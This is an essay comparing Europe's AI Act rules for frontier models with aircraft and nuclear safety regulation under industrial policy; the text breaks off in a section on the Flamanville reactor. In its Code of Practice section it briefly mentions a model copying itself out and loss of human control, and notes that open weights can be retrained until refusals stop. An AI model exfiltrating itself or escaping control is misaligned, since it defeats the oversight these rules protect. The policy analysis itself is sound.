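# How the pursuit of technological sovereignty shapes Europe's approach to frontier AI safety

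## Technological sovereignty, frontier AI safety and the claims to be tested

Technological sovereignty is a region's ability to make, run and control key technologies without needing another power's permission. European governments have pursued it since the 1960s in aircraft, nuclear power, telecommunications and satellites, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI), where American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest systems. They do so mainly through industrial policy, using government money, purchasing and rules to build up chosen industries. Usually they back a champion, a firm or joint project meant to give their region its own supplier of an important technology. In AI the best-known candidate is the French company Mistral AI.

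European governments also worry about the harm the same technology can do. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can help people write software and do research, but also break into computer networks or make weapons. The European Union (EU) therefore regulates these models while it tries to get European ones built. There are serious arguments both that the building effort strengthens the safety requirements and that it weakens them.

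The phrase "technological sovereignty" reached the top of EU policy in 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), wrote that it was not too late to achieve it in some critical areas. The Commission's AI strategy documents were already moving in that direction. The political scientist Daniel Mügge found the slogan "AI made in Europe" in the Coordinated Plan of 2018 and its 2021 update, and a White Paper published between them described a race for global leadership. He thinks the idea of sovereignty spread because it is vague. It can mean Europe against the United States and China, or citizens against large technology companies, and the documents he read lean heavily towards the first meaning. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, then tied the idea to economic decline. *The EU's AI Power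 Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, repeats Draghi's figures that 73% of foundation models (the large models on which other AI products rest) developed since 2017 had come from the United States and 15% from China. In March 2025 nearly a hundred industry leaders backed an open letter calling for a "EuroStack", a European supply of everything from chips to AI models.

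### What frontier AI safety asks of a developer

Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they have to test it, and some of the abilities they find may be dangerous. Frontier AI safety therefore involves testing for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards, protecting the model's weights from theft and reporting serious incidents. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. *Article 55* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, now makes all of these practices a legal duty for developers of the most capable models (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

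The article is short, and the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of July 2025 that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their AI Act duties. CSET, an American research centre, judged the Code's part on safety and security to be the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes in full, commit to examining four risks in every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They then test the model with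 methods that include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. As a rule, independent evaluators also get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide a dangerous capability without removing it. Signatories go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends them, with its reasoning, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

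Safeguards can mean filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, or releasing it in stages. They have to withstand deliberate attempts to break them and suit the way the company distributes the model. The second requirement matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify, whether or not the data and code are public. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. The chapter lists holding back the weights at first as one example of a safety measure.

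The chapter requires companies to protect their models against theft by at least a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an existing attack infrastructure. Companies must also plan for hostile insiders, including a model that copies itself out. This commitment has two limits that matter for Europe. It ends when the developer publishes the weights. It also does not apply to a model that is weaker than at least one model already available for download, so a European developer that trails the best open-weight models, wherever those come from, has no commitment under the Code to protect its own from theft.

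Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

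A company's duties depend on what kind of model it places on the EU market. The ordinary duties are in *Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, free and open-source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
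| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act classifies the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, from the same European Commission text, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Negotiators settled on that number in 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes it outdated.

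Providers can challenge the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The duties stay in force while the Commission decides. Counting the computation takes some judgement. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the total includes computation spent on generating synthetic training data but leaves out failed experiments, and that the estimate need only be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is above the threshold.

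The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or add measures of capability. Any such change needs careful interpretation, because a higher threshold would exempt not only a European developer just above the old one but also every American and Chinese developer in the same position.

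For a European firm, the open-source exemption in practice covers only the two documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights together with information on architecture and usage. It need not publish the training data, so the standard is lower than for a fully open model, which is published with its training data (or a full account of it), code and weights.

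Providers lose the open-source exemption mainly when their model poses systemic risk or their licence is too restrictive. Under Recital 104 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A licence is too restrictive if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, caps the number of users or requires a paid licence for some uses. Charging for access also counts against the provider, but a licence may require credit and include proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses. Many models that the press calls "open source" are open-weight models with restrictive licences, and their providers owe full documentation whatever the size of the model.

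A European firm or public body that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If a foreign developer has explicitly excluded the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties instead.

Signing the Code is optional, but companies that do not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply with their duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral AI and other European developers as signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

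The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as escalating steps. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, it can then call on a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an explanation from the European Commission, describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

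The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text applies it to breaches of the rules, false or missing information, failure to comply with a measure, and refusal of access. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. On paper, a young European champion therefore faces a higher maximum fine relative to its size than Google does. Small and medium-sized signatories of the Code may file less detailed reports. This concession depends on size, not nationality, though European developers are more likely than American ones to be small.

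### Reasons to expect sovereignty to weaken safety, or to strengthen it

One reason for pessimism is that the Commission both supervises frontier models and runs the EU's programmes for getting more AI built. Its *AI Act* page presents the law as part of a wider package with the AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories, which are publicly funded computing centres. Mügge makes a similar complaint about EU strategy, describing a plan in which public authorities and European companies join forces against outside rivals, with hardly any criticism of corporate motives. An official in such an alliance who finds a fault in a European model also damages a colleague's project.

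Csernatoni argues that the EU, under pressure to keep pace with the United States and China, has begun to give up safeguards without fixing what holds its companies back. Her evidence includes the shelved directive on AI liability and the exceptions that lobbying won during the negotiation of the AI Act, among them the exclusion of national-security uses, which a group of member states led by France pushed through. This is good evidence of pressure, but weaker evidence that the EU favours European champions, because the lobbyists she describes included the American technology giants, which gain from looser rules as much as anyone.

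The third reason concerns bargaining power. A region with several suppliers can take one off the market and carry on, but a region with a single home firm would lose the independence it sought by doing so. The firm knows this and does not have to say it. This argument goes a step beyond the alliance that Mügge describes, and it implies that authorities will tend to be more lenient where they have one champion than where several compete.

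Csernatoni also makes much of the opposing case. She argues that Europe can keep strict rules credible only if it has its own AI industry, since critics will otherwise dismiss the rules as bureaucratic overreach. In her view, dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing leaves the EU open to exploitation by rival powers. She notes that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europe at a Paris summit in February 2025 to ease its technology rules. If Europe's hospitals and ministries run on American models, its regulators have to consider what response a large fine might provoke.

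She supports EuroStack partly for the legal leverage, since home-grown infrastructure would keep critical services under European governance. A firm with its staff, premises and bank accounts in Europe cannot easily escape a European order. The gain is limited, though, because the AI Act already binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, and its fines take their worldwide turnover into account. European ownership therefore helps mainly when a foreign provider would rather leave the market than comply.

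The chairs of the safety chapter argued that the EU needs far more technical staff who can judge frontier models independently, and they endorsed a target of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A year later the evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs' example was the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which hired experts from the leading companies by paying well and recruiting quickly. This example supports sovereignty in the sense of independent judgement, but it gives little support to the idea that Europe needs its own AI champion, because the institute built its expertise largely on other countries' models.

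### Three claims that a case could refute

These arguments are too loose to test as they stand. Three narrower claims run through them.

The speed claim is that safety requirements are the reason champions are late, so catching up requires relaxing them. Evidence against it would be a champion that fell behind while the requirements were light, or because of money, management or demand, or one that caught up under the full rules. To support it, a record has to show that a project waited on a particular requirement while competitors not subject to it moved ahead. Csernatoni summarises Draghi's report as attributing much of Europe's weakness to inconsistent and restrictive regulation. She answers that fragmented markets, cautious investors and reliance on foreign cloud companies matter far more, and points out that in 2023 AI companies in the EU raised $8 billion in venture capital, against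 $68 billion in the United States. The timing supports her on the AI Act, because Europe was already far behind before any of the Act's duties for models applied. It does not rule out an effect from older laws or from investors' fear of future ones, and she grants that a reputation for strict rules deters investors.

The openness claim is that making a technology open to inspection and reuse makes it safer as well as more independent. The Commission makes a version of this claim when it justifies the open-source exemption by saying that open models support research and provide transparency. Because the claim is that openness brings both benefits, one case in which it brought independence but no gain in safety is enough to refute it. So is a case in which people credited openness although the parts that mattered for safety stayed closed. Each test must establish exactly what was open, whether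 a specification, the code or the weights. For AI, an obvious difficulty is that the Commission can order a company to recall a model but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

The softening claim is that authorities write weaker rules for their own region's champion, or enforce rules less strictly against it. Testing the claim requires comparing the champion's treatment with that of foreign firms, because loosening a rule for everybody is deregulation, which may be unwise but is not softening in this sense. The claim fails in a case where an authority held its own champion to the same standard as foreign firms, or to a stricter one. It gains support where drafters followed the home firm's wishes at its rivals' expense, or where officials knowingly ignored the home firm's breach while pursuing foreign firms for the same thing.

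### What to check in each case, and what cases can prove

Four things need checking in each case. The first is the text of the rules, including what they required, when they changed and who asked for the change. The second is enforcement, meaning inspections, refused approvals, fines and recalls. The third is the authority's capacity to test, which depends on staff, equipment and access, and on whether the authority measured anything itself or relied on the manufacturer's figures. The fourth is the outcome for safety (accidents, breaches, pollution) and whether the champion became a working supplier.

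Checking the text alone would mislead, since a strict rule may have no effect if the authority enforcing it cannot evaluate models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. If nobody on the Commission's side can carry out a convincing evaluation, the Commission cannot use that power.

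The claims are general, so one clear counterexample can refute them. The claim that safety requirements are what makes champions late, for example, fails if any champion was late for other reasons. But a counterexample shows only that a claim is not always true, and a handful of chosen cases cannot show how often it is true, because some kinds of case are better documented than others. Suppose governments had backed a hundred champions and softened the rules for ten of them. Softening tends to end in scandal, and scandals produce inquiries and archives, so perhaps eight of those ten would be well documented, compared with nine of the other ninety. A historian working from these 17 records would find softening in nearly half, when the true rate was one in ten. The bias can also run the other way, because favours that never led to an accident leave little trace.

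Cases can still show who asked for an exception, who granted it, and what the testers knew at the time. This evidence carries over from one industry to another better than counts do, though not perfectly. Investigators can examine a crashed aircraft and laboratories can measure exhaust fumes, but harm that a frontier model helped to cause may be hard to trace to the model.

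## Concorde and Airbus: European aircraft and a European safety authority

Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together and share the cost and work equally. The treaty had no clause that let either side withdraw. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue, and the work continued. The aircraft, Concorde, entered service in January 1976. Both governments had hoped to sell it around the world, but only their own state airlines, British Airways and Air France, bought it, and they operated 14 between them.

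Britain and France, which sponsored Concorde, also decided whether it was safe. The fullest account of how they did so is *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, the 2002 final report by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, on Concorde's first fatal crash.

### Two certificates and 57 tyre failures

France and Britain each issued their own certificate, so in law the French and British Concordes were two different models. In practice the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) and its British counterpart (CAA) supervised them jointly and met the manufacturers once a year. They applied a special code for supersonic aircraft, which required the manufacturers to protect the equipment around the landing gear so that a burst tyre could not endanger the aircraft. The authorities checked this on one aircraft in October 1973 and recorded no comments. The rules did not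 require anyone to show how a tyre would break up or how heavy the pieces would be, and neither did the rules for other airliners. The authorities assumed that two tyres would burst together less than once in ten million flying hours.

In June 1979, as an Air France Concorde took off from Washington, one tyre lost pressure and its neighbour burst. Pieces of wheel and rubber made holes in three fuel tanks, whose skin was only 1.2 mm thick, and fuel leaked at 4 kg a second until the crew landed again 24 minutes later. The BEA counted 57 burst or deflated tyres during Concorde's service before the crash of 2000. Twelve of these events damaged the wings or tanks, including six that pierced a tank, but none caused a fire.

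After the Washington incident, the French manufacturer Aérospatiale studied tyre bursts and concluded that they were both likelier and more harmful than the certifiers had assumed. It still thought a serious fire unlikely, because holes in the fuel tanks would be small and the leaking fuel would probably not meet anything hot enough to ignite it. In 1981 and 1982 the authorities ordered a warning system for under-inflated tyres, better protection for the brake hydraulics, stronger wheels, and an inspection of wheels and tyres before every take-off. They also ordered tyres that could carry twice the normal load, while the rules for other airliners required one and a half times.

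The manufacturer and the authorities considered reinforcing the underside of Concorde's wings, but after trials at a French test centre in 1980 they decided that it needed no protection. Five more tank punctures followed between 1981 and 1993, all on British Airways aircraft, and most were caused by parts that a bursting tyre had knocked loose. Each time, the engineers looked at the part that had made the hole, and nobody reconsidered reinforcing the wing. One of those parts was a deflector that kept water away from the engines, and even the fix for it was optional for the airlines.

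The changes to tyres and brakes did work. The BEA gives these figures for tyre failures during take-off:

| Years | Flights | Tyre failures on take-off | Failures per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1981 | 24,052 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 1982–1994 | 42,628 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 1995–2000 | 17,261 | 1 | 0.6 |

So tyres failed less often, but a failure could still do as much damage to a tank. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde leaving Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from an American airliner five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, and a 4.5 kg piece of rubber struck the underside of a full tank. Investigators think the blow set the fuel inside moving, and the fuel then burst the tank's thin skin outwards at a different spot. The leak caught fire and the aircraft crashed. All 109 people aboard and four on the ground died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale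 / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*.

### Favouritism or a tiny fleet?

The follow-up after 1979 was weak. The BEA attributes this to the small number of Concordes flying: the authorities and manufacturers dealt slowly with problems, and many items stayed open from one annual meeting to the next. By 2000 the fleet had made about 84,000 flights in 24 years, compared with 3.5 million for the Airbus A300. The governments in charge of the follow-up had also paid for the aircraft, so it is natural to suspect favouritism, but the BEA does not give that as the cause.

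A short safety record can look reassuring by luck. If one in 50 tyre failures on Concorde had been likely to cause a disaster, the chance of getting through 57 failures without one would still have been almost a third. The same fault in a fleet of several hundred aircraft would have come to light within a few years. The BEA also judged that nobody could have predicted the accident, even from a deep analysis of earlier events, because no civil aircraft had ever lost a tank in this way.

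Fleet size does not explain everything. Even in their best years, Concorde's tyres failed about 30 times as often as those of an Airbus A340, and the authorities knew that debris had reached the tanks six times. They could have ordered protection for the tanks without foreseeing exactly how one would burst. Within weeks of the crash, they suspended the aircraft's certificates on the advice of British and French investigators. They required flexible linings in six tanks and a new type of tyre before letting it fly again in November 2001. The earlier judgement about fire also came from Aérospatiale, which the French state owned.

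However, the authorities held Concorde's tyres to a higher standard than other airliners' after 1979, and the BEA does not record any official overruling an inspector. That omission is weak evidence, because the BEA's job was to find causes, not to assign blame. Still, Concorde gives little support to the claim that sponsorship softens oversight. Sponsorship did harm less directly, because the treaty sustained an aircraft that no independent airline wanted, which left regulators with very little experience to learn from. The supervisors of an AI champion with few users would have the same difficulty.

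### How a shared aircraft led to shared rules

In 1969 France and West Germany approved the A300B, the first Airbus. The twin-engined airliner used about a fifth less fuel than its three-engined American rivals, and the British firm Hawker Siddeley designed its wing. These details come from *Joint Airworthiness Authority (JAA) to European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Transition*, a short history by the training company Sofema Online. Because Airbus had partners in several countries, it faced the prospect of dealing with several national authorities, each with its own code. A part that satisfied the French might have needed redesigning for the British.

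In 1970, European aviation authorities began writing common codes for large aeroplanes and engines through a body that became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). According to the reference entry *JAA*, the original purpose was to meet the needs of European industry and of consortia such as Airbus. The common rules were therefore partly meant to help Airbus. They were still strict, because the drafters of JAR-25, the code for large aeroplanes, started from the American code.

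The JAA had no power of its own, so each national authority still issued certificates and could interpret the common text in its own way. In 2002 the EU passed a law creating the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which started work in 2003 and took over the approval of aircraft designs. An EASA certificate now covers every member state, while national authorities still do much of the routine inspection of airlines and workshops. Car approval, by contrast, stayed with national bodies, some of which went on protecting their home manufacturers.

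### Why Airbus needed strict certification

The founding countries had too few airlines to keep Airbus in business, so it had to sell abroad, above all in the United States. Airlines there may not carry passengers in an aircraft type that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not approved. A lenient French certificate might have let Air France fly the A300, but an airline in the United States would still have needed FAA approval.

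A trusted certificate also saves a manufacturer time, because foreign authorities examine only what is new and rely on the home authority for the rest. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes how this worked when EASA checked the airliner before 2017, under an agreement between the EU and the United States. EASA concentrated on the main novelties that had been pointed out to it, on difficult compliance questions, and on points where European and American rules differed. A manufacturer therefore loses sales and time if foreign authorities stop trusting its home regulator, as happened to Boeing in March 2019.

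### The Boeing 737 MAX: a home regulator and its champion

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a version of Airbus's best-selling airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. The MAX's new, larger engines changed how the 737 handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

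Boeing's own staff had done much of the certification work. The FAA lets selected employees of the manufacturer, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how this had worked. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

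In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another model, the 787. It called the result regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise.

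Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The central facts do not depend on the politics, because they come from Boeing's own emails, test records and interviews. But the report is limited as evidence for the softening claim, because the committee did not examine how the FAA treated Airbus over the same years. It showed that the FAA was too close to Boeing, but not that the FAA held foreign manufacturers to a stricter standard.

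### EASA's separate review

EASA had missed the problem too. It accepted the 737 MAX in March 2017, on the same timetable as the FAA, and later explained that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical. A regulator that relies on another's summary will tend to miss the same problems.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. In April EASA told the FAA that it would review the entire flight control system as well as Boeing's repair. EASA (2020) reported that the work took around 20 experts around 20 months.

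The review found faults unrelated to the MCAS software. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that tilts the aircraft, which the original certification should have ruled out under rules already in force. When EASA's pilots tested various failures in Boeing's engineering simulator, the results differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents. Boeing had also not adequately tested how sensor failures would affect a type of precision approach that needs special permission, so EASA banned the 737 MAX from flying such approaches.

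Before the 737 MAX could return to European service, EASA required new flight control software that a single failed sensor could not mislead in the same way, wiring changes, new emergency procedures, practical training for every crew and a test flight without passengers. Boeing also promised to improve the sensor system further and later fit the improvement to aircraft already in service. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, after the FAA had done so in November 2020.

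EASA's review was not fully independent, because the pandemic restricted its access to the simulator and it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure. One could also object that the review doesn't prove European rigour, since a European agency that is hard on Boeing might simply be helping Airbus, whose only large competitor is Boeing, though I find this objection weaker here than it sounds.

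Some of the review's findings also favoured Boeing, most importantly that the 737 MAX stays stable and can land safely with MCAS switched off. Authorities in countries with no airliner of that size to protect, such as Canada, also grounded the aircraft.

EASA's treatment of Airbus is a better test. Airbus designed the long-range A321XLR with a large fuel tank built into the rear fuselage, and Boeing told EASA in a public consultation that the tank could be a fire hazard. EASA set special conditions to protect passengers from a fire outside the aircraft. Airbus had to change the design, and in 2022 it moved the first delivery from late 2023 to 2024. EASA held Europe's own manufacturer to a demanding standard on a point that its foreign rival had raised, which is direct evidence against the softening claim.

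### From launch to parity with Boeing

The A300 first flew in 1972. In 1974 the French, German and American authorities certified it, and it entered service. Despite the American certificate, Airbus sold almost nothing for more than a year in 1976 and 1977. The breakthrough came in 1978, when the American carrier Eastern Air Lines ordered the A300 after trying out four of them. The A320, which became the company's most important product, entered service in 1988. Airbus won more orders than Boeing in 1999 and delivered more airliners for the first time in 2003, 34 years after the launch of the A300 programme.

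This record contradicts the speed claim. Airbus caught up while meeting the same kind of requirements as Boeing. A lack of customers and of a full range of aircraft held it back in the 1970s, and government loans gave it time to acquire both. A particular requirement can delay a manufacturer by months, as happened with the A321XLR, but Airbus was already ahead by then.

Boeing's experience supports the same conclusion. The House committee's staff found that managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics to save money. Boeing got the aircraft certified in under six years, but later could not deliver it to American airlines for 20 months.

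Because the American rules bound both companies, the comparison cannot show how Airbus would have done with lighter rules of its own. It does show that Airbus could succeed without them, given 34 years of patient public support. That may not reassure governments that want a competitive AI model within two or three years.

### Why the pursuit of sovereignty raised standards here

Export markets were the main reason European governments made their aircraft safety rules strict. Concorde flew for the airlines of its two sponsors, and no foreign buyer could demand better protection for its fuel tanks. Airbus could not survive on sales to its sponsors' airlines, so it needed European rules strict enough for the Americans to respect its certificate.

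Accidents in aviation are also hard to hide or dispute. Recorders and wreckage allow investigators from several countries to establish what happened, and authorities can act before the manufacturer has prepared its defence. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within three days of its second crash. Although Concorde was a source of national pride in Britain and France, both countries withdrew its airworthiness certificates within a month of the 2000 crash.

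A regulator above the sponsoring states, EASA, also helped, but only later. It started work in the year that Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries, so it cannot have caused Airbus's rise. It did make it harder for any one government to favour its own manufacturer, and it gave Europe enough staff to check an American aircraft in depth once it had reason to.

The AI Office already supervises general-purpose AI at the EU level, but European developers do not face the pressure that export markets put on Airbus. They do not need an American certificate to sell their models in the United States, so they have much less to gain from a strict regulator at home.

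## French nuclear power: fast construction and the independence of the regulator

Airbus needed the trust of foreign airlines and regulators, but the French nuclear industry needed little foreign trust in its first two decades, because one state-owned utility, EDF, bought most of its reactors and French officials alone decided whether they were safe. Even now, no European body licenses reactors the way EASA, a regulator above the states that sponsor Airbus, approves aircraft.

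### The Messmer plan

In March 1974, a few months after a steep rise in oil prices, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that EDF would order 13 large reactors in two years. Many more followed. France had already given up a reactor of its own design, which EDF found too expensive, so the plan relied on an American one, the pressurised water reactor. The manufacturer Framatome built it under licence from Westinghouse. French engineers altered the design with each series, the licence ended in the early 1980s, and the last series was a French design.

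In the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR*, published in July 2020, France's state auditors describe the result: 58 reactors in three sizes, all derived from Westinghouse technology. Almost three-quarters date from the 1980s, and in 1981 alone EDF connected eight to the grid. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, give the cost of each pair:

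| Size of reactor | Number | Pairs completed | Cost per megawatt (millions of 2010 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 34 | 1978–1987 | 0.82–1.25 |
| 1,300 MW | 20 | 1985–1992 | 1.08–1.53 |
| 1,450 MW | 4 | 2000–2002 | 1.25–1.64 |

A typical 900 MW reactor took five to six years to build. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) attributes this speed to centralised decisions, a high degree of standardisation and stable regulation. EDF designed the plants, managed the sites and ran the finished reactors, while Framatome supplied the reactors. Steady orders let the same teams and suppliers move from one site to the next.

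Speed did not make the reactors cheaper. Grubler used EDF's annual investment reports to estimate that the cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the reactors of 1974 and those of the 1990s, which he called negative learning by doing. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the actual costs, which the state auditors published in 2012, and found a rise by a factor of only about 1.5 between the first pair of reactors and the last. Their figure depends on the choice of end point, since Chooz, the second-to-last pair, cost almost twice as much per megawatt as the first.

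They also found that each earlier reactor of the same type lowered the cost of the next by roughly 0.6%, while every move to a larger design raised it. The estimate is shaky because it rests on 29 pairs of reactors in which size, experience and building time all grew together. But it fits Grubler's view that EDF lost the benefit of experience by repeatedly changing the design. Reactors with fewer unplanned outages and emergency shutdowns also cost more, so some of the extra spending probably improved safety.

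Building reactors in standard series also has a safety drawback, because a fault in one reactor is likely to be present in others of the same series. In late 2021 EDF found corrosion cracks in some of its reactors and shut many reactors for checks and repairs. In 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level since 1988.

### From ministry office to independent authority

In 1973 the government set up a small central service for nuclear safety inside the industry ministry, which also promoted the nuclear programme. The service took its technical advice from an institute within the Atomic Energy Commission, the state body that developed reactors. In 2002 the institute left the Commission and became the IRSN, an independent public body of safety experts.

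A 2006 law made the regulator an independent authority, the ASN, run by five commissioners. The president of the republic and the heads of the two houses of parliament appointed them for a single six-year term, and the government could not dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that the law came four years after EDF had finished the last of the 58 reactors.

EDF built its whole fleet under a regulator that was part of the government. This arrangement does not by itself explain why EDF built so fast, because it also covered the slow projects. At Chooz B1, the first of the 1,450 MW reactors, 142 months passed between the first concrete and the loading of fuel, all of them under ministry regulators. The change of design and falling demand for new plants explain the slowdown better. None of the 58 reactors has suffered a core melt, but core melts are so rare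 that this record is weak evidence of how strict the regulator was.

### Flamanville 3

The next French reactor was the EPR, which Framatome and the German company Siemens began to design in 1989. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, its designers aimed to make a major accident ten times less likely. They gave it a double containment building, four independent sets of safety systems instead of two, and a basin to catch molten fuel. The French and German safety authorities jointly approved the main safety choices in 1995, before a new German government turned against nuclear power in 1998.

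In 2003 Areva, the state-controlled group that by then owned Framatome, sold an EPR to Finland and promised to build it in 48 months. EDF and Areva were rivals for leadership of the industry. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), a report that EDF commissioned from a former industrialist, describes EDF's fear that the Finnish regulator's demands alone would settle the details of the design. In 2004 EDF therefore decided to build its own EPR without further delay at Flamanville in Normandy, which already had two reactors. It poured the first concrete in December 2007 and promised full service in June 2012, 54 months later.

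The state auditors list EDF's later announcements, with the main problem behind each:

| Announcement | Construction cost (billions of 2015 euros) | EDF's target | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 3.8 | Full service, June 2012 | |
| December 2008 | 4.3 | Grid connection, end of 2012 | Civil engineering |
| July 2010 | 5.4 | Grid connection, 2014 | Foundation slab and steel lining |
| July 2011 | 6.5 | Grid connection, 2016 | Work stoppage, and safety tests after Fukushima |
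| December 2012 | 8.7 | Grid connection, 2016 | Crane supports and safety valves |
| September 2015 | 10.5 | Fuel loading, end of 2018 | Lid of the reactor vessel |
| July 2018 | 10.9 | Fuel loading, end of 2019 | Steam pipe welds |
| October 2019 | 12.4 | Fuel loading, end of 2022 | Eight welds in the containment wall |

EDF loaded fuel into the Flamanville 3 reactor in May 2024 and connected it to the grid on 21 December 2024. By then EDF put the construction cost at €13.2 billion, about three and a half times the first estimate. With financing and other costs, the total is €23.7 billion in 2023 euros, according to the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025).

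### The reactor vessel and the Creusot forge

The vessel is the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Engineers know of no way to contain the consequences if it breaks, so the safety case depends on it not breaking. In 2006 the forge at Le Creusot in Burgundy made the domes that close the top and bottom of the Flamanville vessel. An order of December 2005 had just tightened the rules for nuclear pressure equipment. Transitional provisions allowed Areva to use the old rules, but it chose to apply the new ones early.

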